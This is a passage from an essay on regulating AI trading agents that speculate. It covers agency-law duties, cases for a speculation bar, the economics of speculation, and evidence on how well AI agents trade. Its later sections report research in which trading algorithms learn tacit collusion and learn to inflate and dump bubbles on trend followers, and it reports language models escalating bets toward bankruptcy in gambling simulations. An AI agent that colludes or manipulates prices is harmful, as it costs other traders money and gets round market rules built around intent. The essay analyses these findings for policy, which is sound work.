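Open-mandate agents are the difficult case because they choose their own trades rather than just carrying out a principal's decisions. But people are also allowed to let a human fund manager choose how to invest their savings. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the manager owes his clients and whether anyone owes the same to an AI agent's principal.

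### "Just make money" as an instruction

Suppose a woman gives her nephew $2,000 and tells him to just make money. If he agrees, he is legally her agent, and even though the instruction is vague, he may do only what she has authorised, in words or by implication. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes two further duties, a duty of loyalty, which requires him to put her interests ahead of his own, and a duty to act with proper care. In return, she must cover liabilities he takes on while acting within his authority.

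An agent owes his principal a duty of loyalty even when he stays within his authority, as Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents*. He can't use her money to buy his own unwanted shares, even though her instruction doesn't forbid it. If he spends all her money on options that expire the same day, he has probably been careless too, unless he had good reason to think she wanted that.

Professionals have stricter duties. According to Debevoise, an American broker who recommends an investment to an ordinary customer needs a reasonable basis for believing that it is in the customer's best interest, given its costs, the customer's circumstances and the alternatives. Investment advisers owe their clients loyalty and care. A broker or adviser probably breaches these duties if he gives an AI a prompt that ignores the client's objectives, risk tolerance and how soon she may need the money, and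 simply relies on the answer.

"Just make money" is a very generic prompt. A conscientious adviser who heard it from a client would ask what the money is for, when the client needs it back and how much she can afford to lose. Her answers would bring the instruction close to passing the purpose test, and perhaps the mandate test.

An AI agent almost certainly owes no such duties itself. The English law firm Thomson Snell & Passmore explains in *AI and Agency Law* that only people and entities with legal personality, such as companies, can be agents in UK law. An AI system can't consent to the role or answer for its conduct. The American firm Frankfurt Kurnit reaches a similar conclusion in *Agentic AI Part II*, noting that an AI agent can't pay damages or appear in court.

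Companies may owe duties, depending on how they provide the agent. A brokerage or advisory firm that uses AI to advise its clients keeps all its usual obligations. Debevoise adds that anyone who develops or runs a tool that places trades for other people may have to register as a broker. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* raises the question of whether companies whose AI agents carry out transactions for customers owe those customers a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in their best interests.

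Customers who connect their own model to a brokerage account seem to have the least protection, given disclaimers like Robinhood's. A broker may have a harder time disclaiming responsibility for agents it builds into its own app.

Good training can make up for some of this. Riedl and Desai (2025) observe in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer scientists and lawyers have both examined incomplete instructions closely, but that computer scientists have paid much less attention to loyalty and to the people an agent deals with. A model could learn to ask the questions a conscientious adviser asks, but if it failed to ask them, its principal would have no claim against it.

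Debevoise mentions a Reddit user who let ChatGPT manage a live portfolio of very small companies. The portfolio was at first nearly 30% ahead of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, but it was about 24% behind after twelve weeks and later about 35% behind. A human adviser who did this with a client's savings would have to show that the strategy suited the client. The Reddit user chose to run an experiment and was probably the only person responsible for the result.

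For now, the comparison with a fund manager mostly fails, which supports the middle bar. But the difference is one of responsibility, and a company could remove it by accepting a fund manager's duties for every agent it offers. If companies did that, the case for treating open-mandate agents differently from human managers would be much weaker.

### Eight cases

The tests can give different results depending on what exactly the principal said, so the table includes a possible instruction for each case.

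| Case | Instruction | Exposure test | Mandate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund for retirement | "Put $300 into this fund every month until December" | Fails, because shares add to the saver's risk | Passes |
| Currency for a trip | "Change $800 into yen before I fly on 3 May" | Passes, up to what the traveller will spend in Japan | Passes |
| Coastal homeowner's hurricane bet | "Spend up to $1,000 on contracts that pay $20,000 if a hurricane hits our county this season" | Passes, up to the damage her insurance won't cover | Passes |
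| Concert tickets for resale | "Buy four tickets on Friday for up to $150 each and resell them by June" | Fails | Passes |
| Computing capacity ahead of need | "Make sure we always have enough" | Passes, up to the company's expected need | Fails, with no amount or end date |
| Company's idle cash | "Keep it wherever it earns the most" | Mostly fails, but moving cash to a safer bank passes | Fails, with no amount or end date |
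| Launching a memecoin | "Just make money" | Fails | Fails |
| Selig's refrigerator | "Stake my Ether and buy groceries with the rewards" | Fails | Fails, with no end date |

The tests disagree about the index fund, the concert tickets and the computing capacity.

The exposure test gives its worst result on index funds. Read strictly, it would bar an agent from saving regularly in a cheap, diversified fund, which is one of the most sensible things it could do with someone's money. An explicit exemption for diversified funds would be cleaner than a generous reading of the test, in which the saver already faces a risk of running out of money in old age and shares reduce that risk over thirty years. That may be true, but a gambler could make the same claim about almost any investment with a high expected return.

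The mandate test does badly on the concert tickets. Buying them to resell is speculation by any of the usual definitions, but the instruction is very precise. If it didn't mention reselling, it could have come from a family of four who want to see the band.

With computing capacity, the problem is the wording. A company that trains AI models has good reason to reserve computing time before the price rises, and it could pass the mandate test by stating a number of hours and an end date. Reserving early is also one of the few hedges it has. According to John Lothian News, the heads of the trading firms FalconX and DRW have urged the CFTC to speed up rules for derivatives on computing power, because companies are spending huge sums on data centres without tools to hedge the cost. The exposure test would still stop the company from reserving twice what it expects to use and selling the rest at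 a profit.

The hurricane bet is close to ordinary insurance. If the homeowner would have to pay for $20,000 of storm damage herself, contracts that pay $20,000 protect her. If she buys contracts that pay $100,000, the other $80,000 is a bet. For someone who lives far inland, the whole payout would be a bet.

Even her contracts don't match her losses exactly, because they pay out when a hurricane hits the county, whether or not it damages her roof. Posner and Weyl would accept this, since they only require the payout to be correlated with the loss. They are undecided about prediction markets in general, but they think there might be a strong case for some political ones and doubt that bets on celebrities' lives are worth allowing.

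In the remaining cases, a rule based on need can forbid things that a ban on speculation would allow. Moving a company's cash between savings accounts creates almost no price risk, so even the full bar would permit it, but it fails the mandate test and mostly fails the exposure test. A memecoin is a token, usually based on a joke, that people buy mainly in the hope of reselling it. An agent that launches one and sells the coins immediately takes little price risk itself, but it gives other people something to speculate on. That is arguably worse, and a bar that covered only the agent's own speculation might not prevent it.

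Selig described his refrigerator at a CFTC forum on 28 October 2026. It stakes Ether, the Ethereum blockchain's cryptocurrency, and puts the rewards towards groceries. According to EconoTimes, he used it to ask whether the developer of such a program must register, who is responsible for what it does, and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades. If nobody can identify the refrigerator's owner, it counts as an ownerless agent.

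The tests also give different results for the refrigerator. It passes the purpose test because food is a real need. It fails the exposure test because locking up Ether reduces none of the household's risks and makes the Ether harder to sell if the price falls. It also fails the mandate test, but would pass if the instruction gave an amount and an end date. Staking Ether the household already owns isn't speculation in the sense used so far, because it adds no new price risk, but buying Ether to stake it would add some.

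A regulator could get better results by combining the tests. It could apply the mandate test to everything an agent buys, and the exposure test only to derivatives and event contracts, where betting is easiest and losses can be largest. The retirement saver could then keep her index fund and the homeowner could insure her roof, but an agent acting for someone far inland couldn't buy the hurricane contracts. Ticket resale and quick bets on ordinary shares would remain legal as long as the principal set the terms. But somebody would have to check the finances of every principal whose agent trades derivatives or event contracts.

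## Who gains and who loses when agents speculate

Checking the finances of everyone whose agent trades derivatives or event contracts would be expensive, and it is only worth doing if speculation does more harm than good. The complaint that speculation mostly moves money from losers to winners is true of only some trades. There is good evidence on who loses, and some of it now covers AI agents.

### News that arrives a day early

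*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that news can be very valuable to one person and worthless to everyone as a group. Suppose Maya and Tom each have 1,000 bushels of wheat in storage, and the price is $6 a bushel. The government will publish its harvest estimate tomorrow. A poor harvest will raise the price to $7, a good one will lower it to $5, and both are equally likely.

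Maya spends $200 on a satellite forecast that tells her today what the estimate will be. If the harvest is poor, she buys Tom's wheat at $6 and gains $1,000 when the price reaches $7. If it is good, she sells him her own wheat at $6 and avoids a loss of $1,000. Either way, Tom ends up $1,000 worse off than if they hadn't traded. There are still 2,000 bushels of wheat, so the two of them together are worse off by the $200 spent on the forecast.

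Next year Tom buys the forecast too. Neither can now profit from the other, since both know what the wheat will be worth. They have spent $400 on news they would have gotten for free a day later.

Hirshleifer's example is a community of identical people, each of whom will receive 200 units of corn next year if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad. If only one person learns that conditions will be good, he can sell his claim to the bad-year corn, which he knows is worthless, and end up with 333 units instead of 200. If everyone learns it at the same time, prices adjust and they end up with their original 200. Hirshleifer concluded that the community should pay nothing for such news.

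He was writing about what he called foreknowledge, meaning early knowledge of facts that will come out anyway. A modern example is a company's quarterly profits. The argument also assumes that people can use the news only to trade. If the forecast arrived before planting, farmers could grow more wheat ahead of a shortage, and everyone would gain.

Even then, Maya does no good if she keeps the forecast to herself, because the farmers still see the old price. But once she has bought her wheat, she has a reason to tell everyone that the harvest will be poor, because the price will then rise sooner, so speculators can spread useful information. Hirshleifer argues that their profit need not depend on how useful the information is, so they may spend far too much on getting it first.

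Disagreement makes the problem worse. In another of his examples, a horse race costs $100 to hold, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. An owner who is sure of his horse expects to win $90 by betting on it, which isn't enough to pay for the race. Two such owners would share the cost and hold the race, although at least one of them is wrong about his horse.

### What speculators do for everyone else

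The usual defence of speculators is that they supply liquidity and make prices more accurate. A farmer who wants to sell wheat futures may not find a mill that wants to buy on the same day, but a speculator can buy them instead.

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators should also make prices steadier. To push prices further from their normal level, a speculator would have to buy when they are high and sell when they are low, and anyone who keeps doing that loses money. Hart and Kreps (1986), in *Price Destabilizing Speculation*, replied that speculators buy when a price is likely to rise, which need not be when it is low. They gave an example:

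- In most periods a commodity sells for $10, but about once in a hundred periods demand is enormous and it sells for $1,000.
- A warning comes before every period of enormous demand, but nine out of ten warnings are false.
- After a warning, speculators buy 50 units at $10 and store them. Only 30 survive storage, but a one-in-ten chance of selling at $1,000 easily makes up for that.
- If the warning was false and no new one has appeared, they sell the 30 units at once, and the price falls to $9.

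This happens about 8% of the time. The speculators are rational and make money on average, yet the price varies more than it would without them. Hart and Kreps admit that they "cooked" the example, and its consumers are better off because they sometimes pay $9 instead of $10. Stein (1987) pointed out in *Informational Externalities* that steady prices and human welfare are different things. So the example refutes Friedman's claim but is a weak argument against speculation.

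Friedman's argument also applies only to speculators who make money. If AI agents lose money on average, the argument gives no reason to expect them to steady prices.

The claim about accuracy has a more precise theory behind it. In Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), a share's return has a part that traders can discover by paying a cost c and a part that nobody can predict. Traders who don't pay can still learn something from the price. If the price revealed everything, nobody would pay for research. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and research would be very profitable. The market settles in between, where the extra profit of the informed traders just covers their costs. Under Grossman and Stiglitz's assumptions, as long as some traders are informed and others aren't,

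1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ² is the share of the discoverable part that the price reveals. The letter a stands for how strongly traders dislike risk, and n for how much the discoverable part varies compared with the unpredictable part. If n is 1 and ac is 0.05, about 10.5% of the discoverable part stays hidden. The informed traders' profits therefore pay for information that everyone else can use, a benefit that Hirshleifer's example leaves out.

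### When speculators are cheap and numerous

AI agents make research much cheaper. If the cost in the last example falls by 90%, only about 1% of the discoverable part stays hidden. That is a benefit, but another 90% cut would add less than one percentage point. Grossman and Stiglitz also expect trading to almost stop when research is so cheap that nearly everyone is informed, because people who agree about a share's value have little reason to trade it.

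Cheap research doesn't remove the waste Hirshleifer described either. If the forecast cost $2 instead of $200, but a thousand people bought it, they would spend $2,000 in total on the same early news. The waste depends on total spending, which cheaper tools can easily increase.

The benefit also depends on agents finding new information. If they trade without knowing anything others don't, they add noise. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, more noise attracts just enough new informed traders to leave prices as accurate as before. The agents' principals would then be paying for other people's research, with no extra benefit to society.

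In *Informational Externalities and Welfare-Reducing Speculation*, Stein found that new speculators can lower overall welfare even when they are perfectly rational. They share risk, which is good, but they can also make the price harder for existing traders to interpret.

Liquidity is the most plausible benefit of uninformed agents. Irene Aldridge, a researcher in quantitative finance, expects amateurs with AI to bring money to neglected assets, according to the Chinese report *散户的外挂来了？* (凤凰网, 2026). She also worries that similar models will make prices more volatile. An agent provides liquidity if it waits with a standing offer, but uses it up if it always trades immediately at the going price. A rule that treated all speculation alike would ignore this difference.

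### How people do at day trading

We can't tell from the theory whether the people who delegate their trading will win or lose. The best evidence comes from day traders, who buy and sell the same thing within a day and are almost certainly speculating.

*The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014) uses records of every trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006. About 450,000 people day-traded each year. Of the 277,000 who day-traded more than about $20,000 worth of shares in a year, around 20% made money after costs.

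Most of these were probably lucky. Some day traders are skilled, but one good year is weak evidence of skill. Barber and colleagues ranked traders by their results in one year and tracked them through the next. Only the top 4,000 or so, less than 1% of all day traders, reliably went on to make money after costs. The top 500 earned 0.38% a day. The tens of thousands who had lost money the year before lost another 0.29% a day, including 0.17 points in commissions and tax.

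These traders weren't mainly providing liquidity. Even among the most profitable ones, nearly two thirds of trades came from orders priced to execute immediately.

The results from Brazil are worse. *Day Trading a Bust?* (LeCompte) reports that 19,646 people started day trading futures on the country's main share index between 2013 and 2015. BloombergQuint's *Day Traders in Brazil Study Would've Done Better With 9-to-5 Job* reports that 1,551 of them kept going for at least 300 days. In *Day Trading for a Living?*, Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti (2019) found that 97% of this group lost money. Only 1.1% earned more than the minimum wage, and about 0.5% earned more than a bank teller. In an earlier version of the paper, Chague and colleagues put the best trader's income at $310 a day, with typical swings of $2,560. They found no evidence that people got better with practice.

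Index futures don't pay dividends or finance companies. Every gain on one is someone else's loss, and brokers and exchanges charge both sides. Shareholders as a group, however, receive the companies' profits. An investor can get part of those profits from an index fund with very little trading, so an agent that trades shares has to beat the index to be worth having.

### How AI agents do

Tests on past data can overstate how well AI agents trade. A model trained on news from 2024, for example, may have learned which shares went up that year. Shaw (2026), in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried*, reports that agents tested on past data by the bank JPMorgan Chase beat a standard mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds every time, but the bank's researchers couldn't rule out that the models had used such information.

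Live trading avoids this problem, and so do replays of months that came after a model's training. Five tests are worth comparing, although the last avoids the problem only in part:

- Alpha Arena was a crypto contest run by the lab Nof1, which gave six models $10,000 each. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reported the results.
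- *StockBench* (2025) let models trade shares over four months that came after their training.
- Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, studied two systems that their own company had built. In the first, users put real money into agents that traded 12 memecoins.
- HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes ten models trading on live prices, mainly in currencies.
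- Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, replayed most of 2026 for six models, showing them each headline only after its publication. The training data of three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 5.5) ran into 2026, so they may remember part of the period. In the runs compared here, Wang disguised company names and dates to make this less likely.

| Test | Models | Money and period | Result |
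|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena (ForkLog) | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen3 Max | $10,000 each, about two weeks to 3 November 2025 | From +22% to −59%; four of six lost money |
| *StockBench* | Several, including two Qwen3 models | Four months | Most beat buying and holding, which returned 0.4%; several made over 2% |
| Memecoin agents (Barton and colleagues) | Qwen3-235B | Users' own money, 21 days to 18 March 2026 | 16.2% of 3,505 accounts made money; the median account lost about half |
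| HKU Business School | Ten, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 | $100,000 each, six weeks from April 2026 | From about +10% to −15% |
| Wang | GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.2 3B | $100,000 per run, 2 January to 11 November 2026 | Model averages from −0.6% to +8.1%, against +12.1% for an S&P 500 fund |

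Wang's test is the most informative because it includes trading costs, compares the agents with an index, and repeats many of the runs. Each trade cost at least 0.05%, and more for overnight price jumps and large orders. Two runs of the same model on the same market ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so the short contests with one run per model are weak evidence of which model is best.

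Wang also replayed the falling market of 2022 and the crash and recovery of 2020, for 91 runs in all. No agent in any run earned significantly more than its exposure to the market and to broad groups of shares would explain. The agents' picks did about as well as random shares from the same sector on the same day.

The agents favored companies with good news, but this didn't help them. Two of the models did no worse when Wang removed the headlines or replaced them with ones about the wrong company. One hour after a headline came out, no measurable price move was left to profit from. In Grossman and Stiglitz's terms, these agents look more like noise traders than informed ones.

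In 2022 all six models lost less than the index on average, mostly because they kept about half their money in cash. In 2020 they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at the bottom, and only 42% in June, after most of the recovery. They made the mistake, which people also make, of selling as prices fell and buying back too late.

The agents were good at following instructions. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, it held about 30 percentage points less in shares in every comparison. A simple rule of buying shares as they rise returned 19.0% in 2026, more than any model's average return. The agents therefore seem better at carrying out a strategy than at finding one, which supports treating instructed agents differently from those with an open mandate.

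Wang's models were small or mid-sized, so a company's strongest model might do better. But Barton and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 and two cheaper Qwen models the same 416 crypto trading situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. Claude cost $203.61 to run, and the cheaper of the Qwen models cost $8.25. The test replayed short-term trades, so it provides little evidence about picking shares for a year.

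AI does come out ahead in some tests. In *StockBench*, its lead was a couple of points over four months, well within the differences Wang found between identical runs. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that agents trading live often beat buying and holding, but the same agent trading Tesla shares lost 39% with one model and gained 22% with another. In *AI cannot pick stocks*, Klement (2026) describes a test on disguised Chinese shares from January 2024 to April 2026, in which Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3%, against 36.9% for the index, while Kimi lost 24.2%. The 85.3% gain is hard to dismiss, but Wang notes that in a similar benchmark, most of the agents' earnings on Chinese shares came from market and style exposure, which an investor could get more cheaply.

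*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking recent success, a 34.5% gain in a simulated account from March to August 2026, against 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund. But the account ran on fixed rules, and language models took part only in later replays.

### Where the money went

The median account with a memecoin agent lost half its value in three weeks, but users as a group withdrew 92% of the cryptocurrency they had deposited. This suggests that much of what the typical user lost went to other users, though some deposits may never have been traded.

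Agents paid a 2.3% fee on each swap, so an agent that bought a coin and sold it again needed the price to rise nearly 5% to break even. On the roughly $20 million that the agents traded, fees come to about $460,000. Most of that went to the system itself, and the rest went to people who supplied the coins for trading.

This excuse doesn't apply to Barton and colleagues' second system, whose agents traded perpetuals (futures with no expiry date), mostly with pretend money at real prices. Over about seven weeks, they were down $148,000 before fees and $217,000 after them. In one week in August, 15% of the active agents were ahead, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, so these traders may have been better than average, but the gap is large.

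Much of the damage came from leverage. The agents typically borrowed to hold positions five times their deposit, no matter how volatile the price was. The exchange forcibly closes a position when its losses have nearly used up the deposit. This happened to only 3.2% of positions, but they accounted for 74% of gross losses. Asking agents to state how far they were from a forced closure didn't help. A fixed rule that closed each trade after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position, but the agents still wouldn't have been profitable.

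### Letting a model choose its own bets

An agent can also lose money by staying in a game it should have left. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six language models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so each $10 bet lost $1 on average. A model could stop at any time, and when it knew the odds, its best choice was to stop at once.

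Lee and colleagues ran 3,200 games per model, 50 for each combination of 32 versions of the prompt and two betting rules. One rule fixed every bet at $10, and the other let the model bet anything from $5 to $100. Depending on the model, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy with fixed bets, compared with between 5% and 72% when the model chose the amount.

Larger bets make bankruptcy more likely, so Lee and colleagues ran a second test in which both groups had the same maximum bet. One group had to bet the maximum every time, while the other could bet less. Averaged over the three models in this test, the group that could bet less still went bankrupt more often at every maximum, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

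A further experiment with Llama 3.1 8B suggests why. The model went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep the stake it first picked, and in 85% when it could pick a new one each round. With a fixed stake, it usually stopped after its first loss or never started, but with a free choice it kept playing for about 16 rounds. Choosing again after a loss seems to get the model into trouble, as it often does people.

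In a related investment game, asking models to set their own profit target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, while telling them to maximise their money had no such effect. In nearly half of the games where models set a target, they raised it as they played. Letting an agent choose its own profit target may therefore be more dangerous than telling it to make as much money as it can.

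The six models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, and the "mini" versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and none of them appears in the 2026 trading tests above. Newer models may well stop betting sooner. The results also varied too much between models to support a general claim about AI. They do suggest a simple precaution: fixing the size of each bet in advance. The customer who buys $100 of stock after each 2% drop has already done this. A cap on order size, like Coinbase's, is weaker because the agent can still change its bets below the cap. A cap on the day's total would at least limit losses.

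### Would a bar be unfair to small investors?

Professional firms have traded by algorithm for decades. Much of their software follows fixed rules and wouldn't count as an AI agent, so even the full bar might not cover it. Ordinary investors would then lose the use of AI agents for speculation, while their richest competitors could keep trading by algorithm.

Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) describes Americans using AI to write their own trading algorithms. 凤凰网's report includes one such amateur, Joel Rieger, a former software sales executive in Los Angeles. He spent more than a year of evenings and weekends writing an options-trading program that did little better than an index fund, and gave up. With Claude, he made major progress in about an hour. If agents were barred from speculating, a hedge fund could still hire programmers, but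 Rieger couldn't.

One reply is that equal access to trading doesn't benefit people if they are likely to lose money at it. Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood's AI Agents Won't Help You Beat the Market* (2026) notes that most people who actively trade individual stocks lose money or do worse than the market. Rieger's first attempt at letting the model trade lost 25%. He says the rebuilt version is up about 14% this year, but he trusts it with only about 5% of his portfolio and still checks its logs every day.

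If agents mostly add noise, the reply becomes stronger, because better-informed traders profit from the agents' losses. Giving everyone an agent could then widen the gap that motivates the fairness objection. It is also unclear whether professionals are rapidly adopting AI agents themselves. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts*, reports that professional traders cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

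However, the reply compares agents with an index fund. Without an agent, many of these customers would trade by hand, and probably badly, rather than buy an index fund. An agent might lose less than its principal would have lost alone, by sticking to her rules or holding more cash, and barring it would then make her worse off. But an agent also makes it easy to trade far more often, and in Taiwan more than half of the losing traders' losses came from trading costs.

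A broker could settle much of this by giving agents to a random half of the customers who ask for one and making the rest wait a year. It would compare what each group earned across all their accounts, after trading costs and the price of the AI, and follow both groups through at least one falling market. Counting only the agent's account would miss the effect of customers trading less by hand, and comparing volunteers with everyone else would confuse the agent's effect with existing differences between people who want an agent and people who don't.

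If the customers with agents came out ahead, the fairness objection would be strong, and a full bar would be hard to justify on their behalf. The objection would be much weaker if they came out behind. The broker should also record whether each agent followed its principal's strategy or chose its own, because it is quite possible that the first kind helps people and the second hurts them.

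## Whether AI traders make markets less stable

Trades by AI agents can also hurt people who have never used an agent, because trades move prices. If thousands of agents sell the same stock on the same morning, its other holders lose money too, and those who need cash that day can't wait for the price to recover.

### Herding and forced selling

Herding happens when many traders make the same trade at once. Suppose 10,000 investors have agents that run on the same model, and news breaks that a small chip maker has lost its biggest customer. Most of the agents read the headline within seconds, reach the same conclusion and sell. With few buyers, the price falls further than the news justifies. Human traders would have seen the news at different times and disagreed about it, so some would have bought what others were selling.

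In a feedback loop, a fall in price makes traders sell, which lowers the price further. Leverage is a common cause. Suppose a group of agents holds $10 million of a token, $8 million of it bought with borrowed money, and the agents are not allowed to hold more than five times their own money. Bad news then lowers the price by 2%.

1. The tokens are now worth $9.8 million, and the agents' own money has shrunk from $2 million to $1.8 million.
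2. Five times $1.8 million is $9 million, so they have to sell $800,000 worth.
3. If every $1 million of sales lowers the price by 1.5%, these sales lower it by another 1.2%.
4. That costs the agents another $108,000, so they have to sell $432,000 more, and so on.

Each round is smaller than the last, and the price ends up 4.4% lower instead of 2%. The total depends heavily on how much the agents have borrowed:

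| Holdings as a multiple of own money | First forced sale | Total fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no borrowing) | $0 | 2.0% |
| 2 | $200,000 | 2.3% |
| 5 | $800,000 | 4.4% |
| 10 | $1.8 million | 11.5% |

Five is a realistic multiple, since the agents that Barton and colleagues watched trading perpetuals typically held positions of that size.

The loop stops early if someone with cash, possibly another AI agent, decides the token has become cheap and buys it. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) therefore expect AI either to increase the risk of a crisis or to stabilise the financial system, depending on how the system responds.

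### Learning to collude without an agreement

Traders with private information can make more money by trading less. Suppose Ada and Ben both know that a share trading at $100 is worth $112, and every 100 shares they buy raises the price by $1. They both pay the final price.

| Ada buys | Ben buys | Final price | Ada's profit | Ben's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | $106 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
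| 400 | 300 | $107 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| 400 | 400 | $108 | $1,600 | $1,600 |

Ada and Ben do best together if each buys 300, but each is then tempted to buy 400. Human traders usually have to talk to each other to keep up this restraint, and competition authorities look for evidence of such talks. But Ada and Ben could manage without talking if each watched the price. As long as it stops at $106, they both keep buying 300 in similar situations. If it goes higher, they both buy 400 the next time, and if this goes on long enough, whoever cheated loses more than they gained.

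In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether algorithms would learn to do this by themselves. In their simulated market, two speculators knew what an asset was worth. They traded alongside noise traders, who placed random orders, and investors who ignored the news and bought less as the price rose. A market maker set the price.

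Each speculator was a Q-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error. It keeps a table of how much profit it expects in the long run from each possible order in each situation. Here a situation consisted of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. After every trade, the algorithm corrected one entry in its table:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

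Dou and colleagues set α, the weight on new experience, at 0.01, and ρ, the weight on future profits, at 0.95. At first the algorithms mostly chose orders at random, and later mostly chose the order with the highest estimate. They couldn't communicate and had no information that a rival existed. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the market and ended a session only when neither algorithm had changed its strategy for a million periods.

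When there was little noise trading, the algorithms earned about 10% more than they would have by competing, which was roughly three quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel could have made. For Ada and Ben, that would mean about $1,750 each.

The algorithms had learned to respond to the last price. When the researchers forced one of them to trade more aggressively for a single period, both traded aggressively in the next period and lost money as a result. When the researchers removed the last price from the algorithms' inputs, the extra profit disappeared. Dou and colleagues call this kind of collusion "artificial intelligence".

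The algorithms also held back when there was a lot of noise trading, but for a reason that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Large orders do very badly when noise traders happen to buy at the same time and push up the price. After such a loss, an algorithm lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are and stops placing them, so the estimate is never corrected. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because the algorithm keeps placing the order that did well until its estimate comes back down. Both algorithms therefore trade too cautiously, which increases both their profits. When one was forced to trade aggressively in this version, the other did not retaliate.

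Either way, Dou and colleagues found that more collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. Ada and Ben's restraint also makes prices less accurate, since the price of a share worth $112 stops at $106 instead of $108. Both effects harm other traders, but they are different from a crash.

Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say there wasn't one. He has a point about the word, particularly for traders who are merely too cautious. But other traders get the same worse prices whatever the behaviour is called, and a law against agreements won't cover it.

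A better reason for doubt is how long the algorithms took to learn. Each session lasted between 20 million and 50 billion periods, with the same rival throughout. Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds often train algorithms in simulated markets before using them. But competing firms don't normally train their algorithms together, and it is unclear whether algorithms trained separately would learn to cooperate when they traded against each other.

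Goldstein (2026) argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that experiments on AI carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because an algorithm has no information about whether it is in a laboratory. This is a good argument about the traders, but the market in the experiments is still artificial.

### Pumping up prices for trend followers

The algorithms in that experiment reacted to the situation in front of them. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes what happens when they can also plan ahead. The Wharton School publicised the research in October with Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026). The simulated market now includes trend followers, who buy because the price has been rising and sell because it has been falling. With invented prices, the scheme works like this:

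1. Good news raises the true value of an asset from $100 to $105.
2. The AI speculators all buy heavily and push the price to $110.
3. Trend followers see the rise and buy as well.
4. The speculators sell to them, and the price falls back to $105.

The speculators profit on the way up and on the way down, while trend followers who bought near the top lose money.

The scheme should be hard to coordinate for two reasons. Once the bubble is large, each speculator has an incentive to sell before the others do. And if one of them does not join in the buying and no bubble forms, the others have few ways to punish it. Dou reports that the algorithms overcame both problems without communicating, by following rules about how to respond to past prices. When trend following was strong, they settled on creating and exploiting bubbles.

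This threatens stability more than the earlier result does, because prices now overshoot and then reverse. Goldstein thinks regulators may have to change their approach to manipulation as well as collusion, since they have traditionally looked for communication or intent.

### Do language models create bubbles?

The scheme needs trend followers, and some language models seem to trade like them. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, tested 14 models in simulated markets, usually with 20 agents all running the same model. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and traded for 20 rounds. Each round, cash earned 5% interest and a share paid an average dividend of 0.7, so a share was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 throughout. The agents could not borrow or sell short.

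With DeepSeek V3, prices stayed almost exactly at 14. With Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o Mini, they were typically off by more than 10. Results also differed between versions of the same model, as prices with the newer Llama 3.3 70B were typically off by only about 0.2.

Across all models, the agents expected recent price changes to continue. A 10% rise in the latest round added about six percentage points to the gain they forecast over the next ten rounds, although nothing else about the share had changed. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do, which makes a bad forecast more dangerous.

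Mixing models helped only sometimes. Adding DeepSeek V3 agents to a market of GPT-4o Mini agents brought prices much closer to 14, but other mixed markets were about as bad as the worse model alone. Changing the prompt was more reliable. Ouyang and Sui found that bubbles shrank when the prompt told agents to avoid particular biases and grew when it encouraged those biases.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated an experiment first done with people. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods, and their forecasts determined the price:

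price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05

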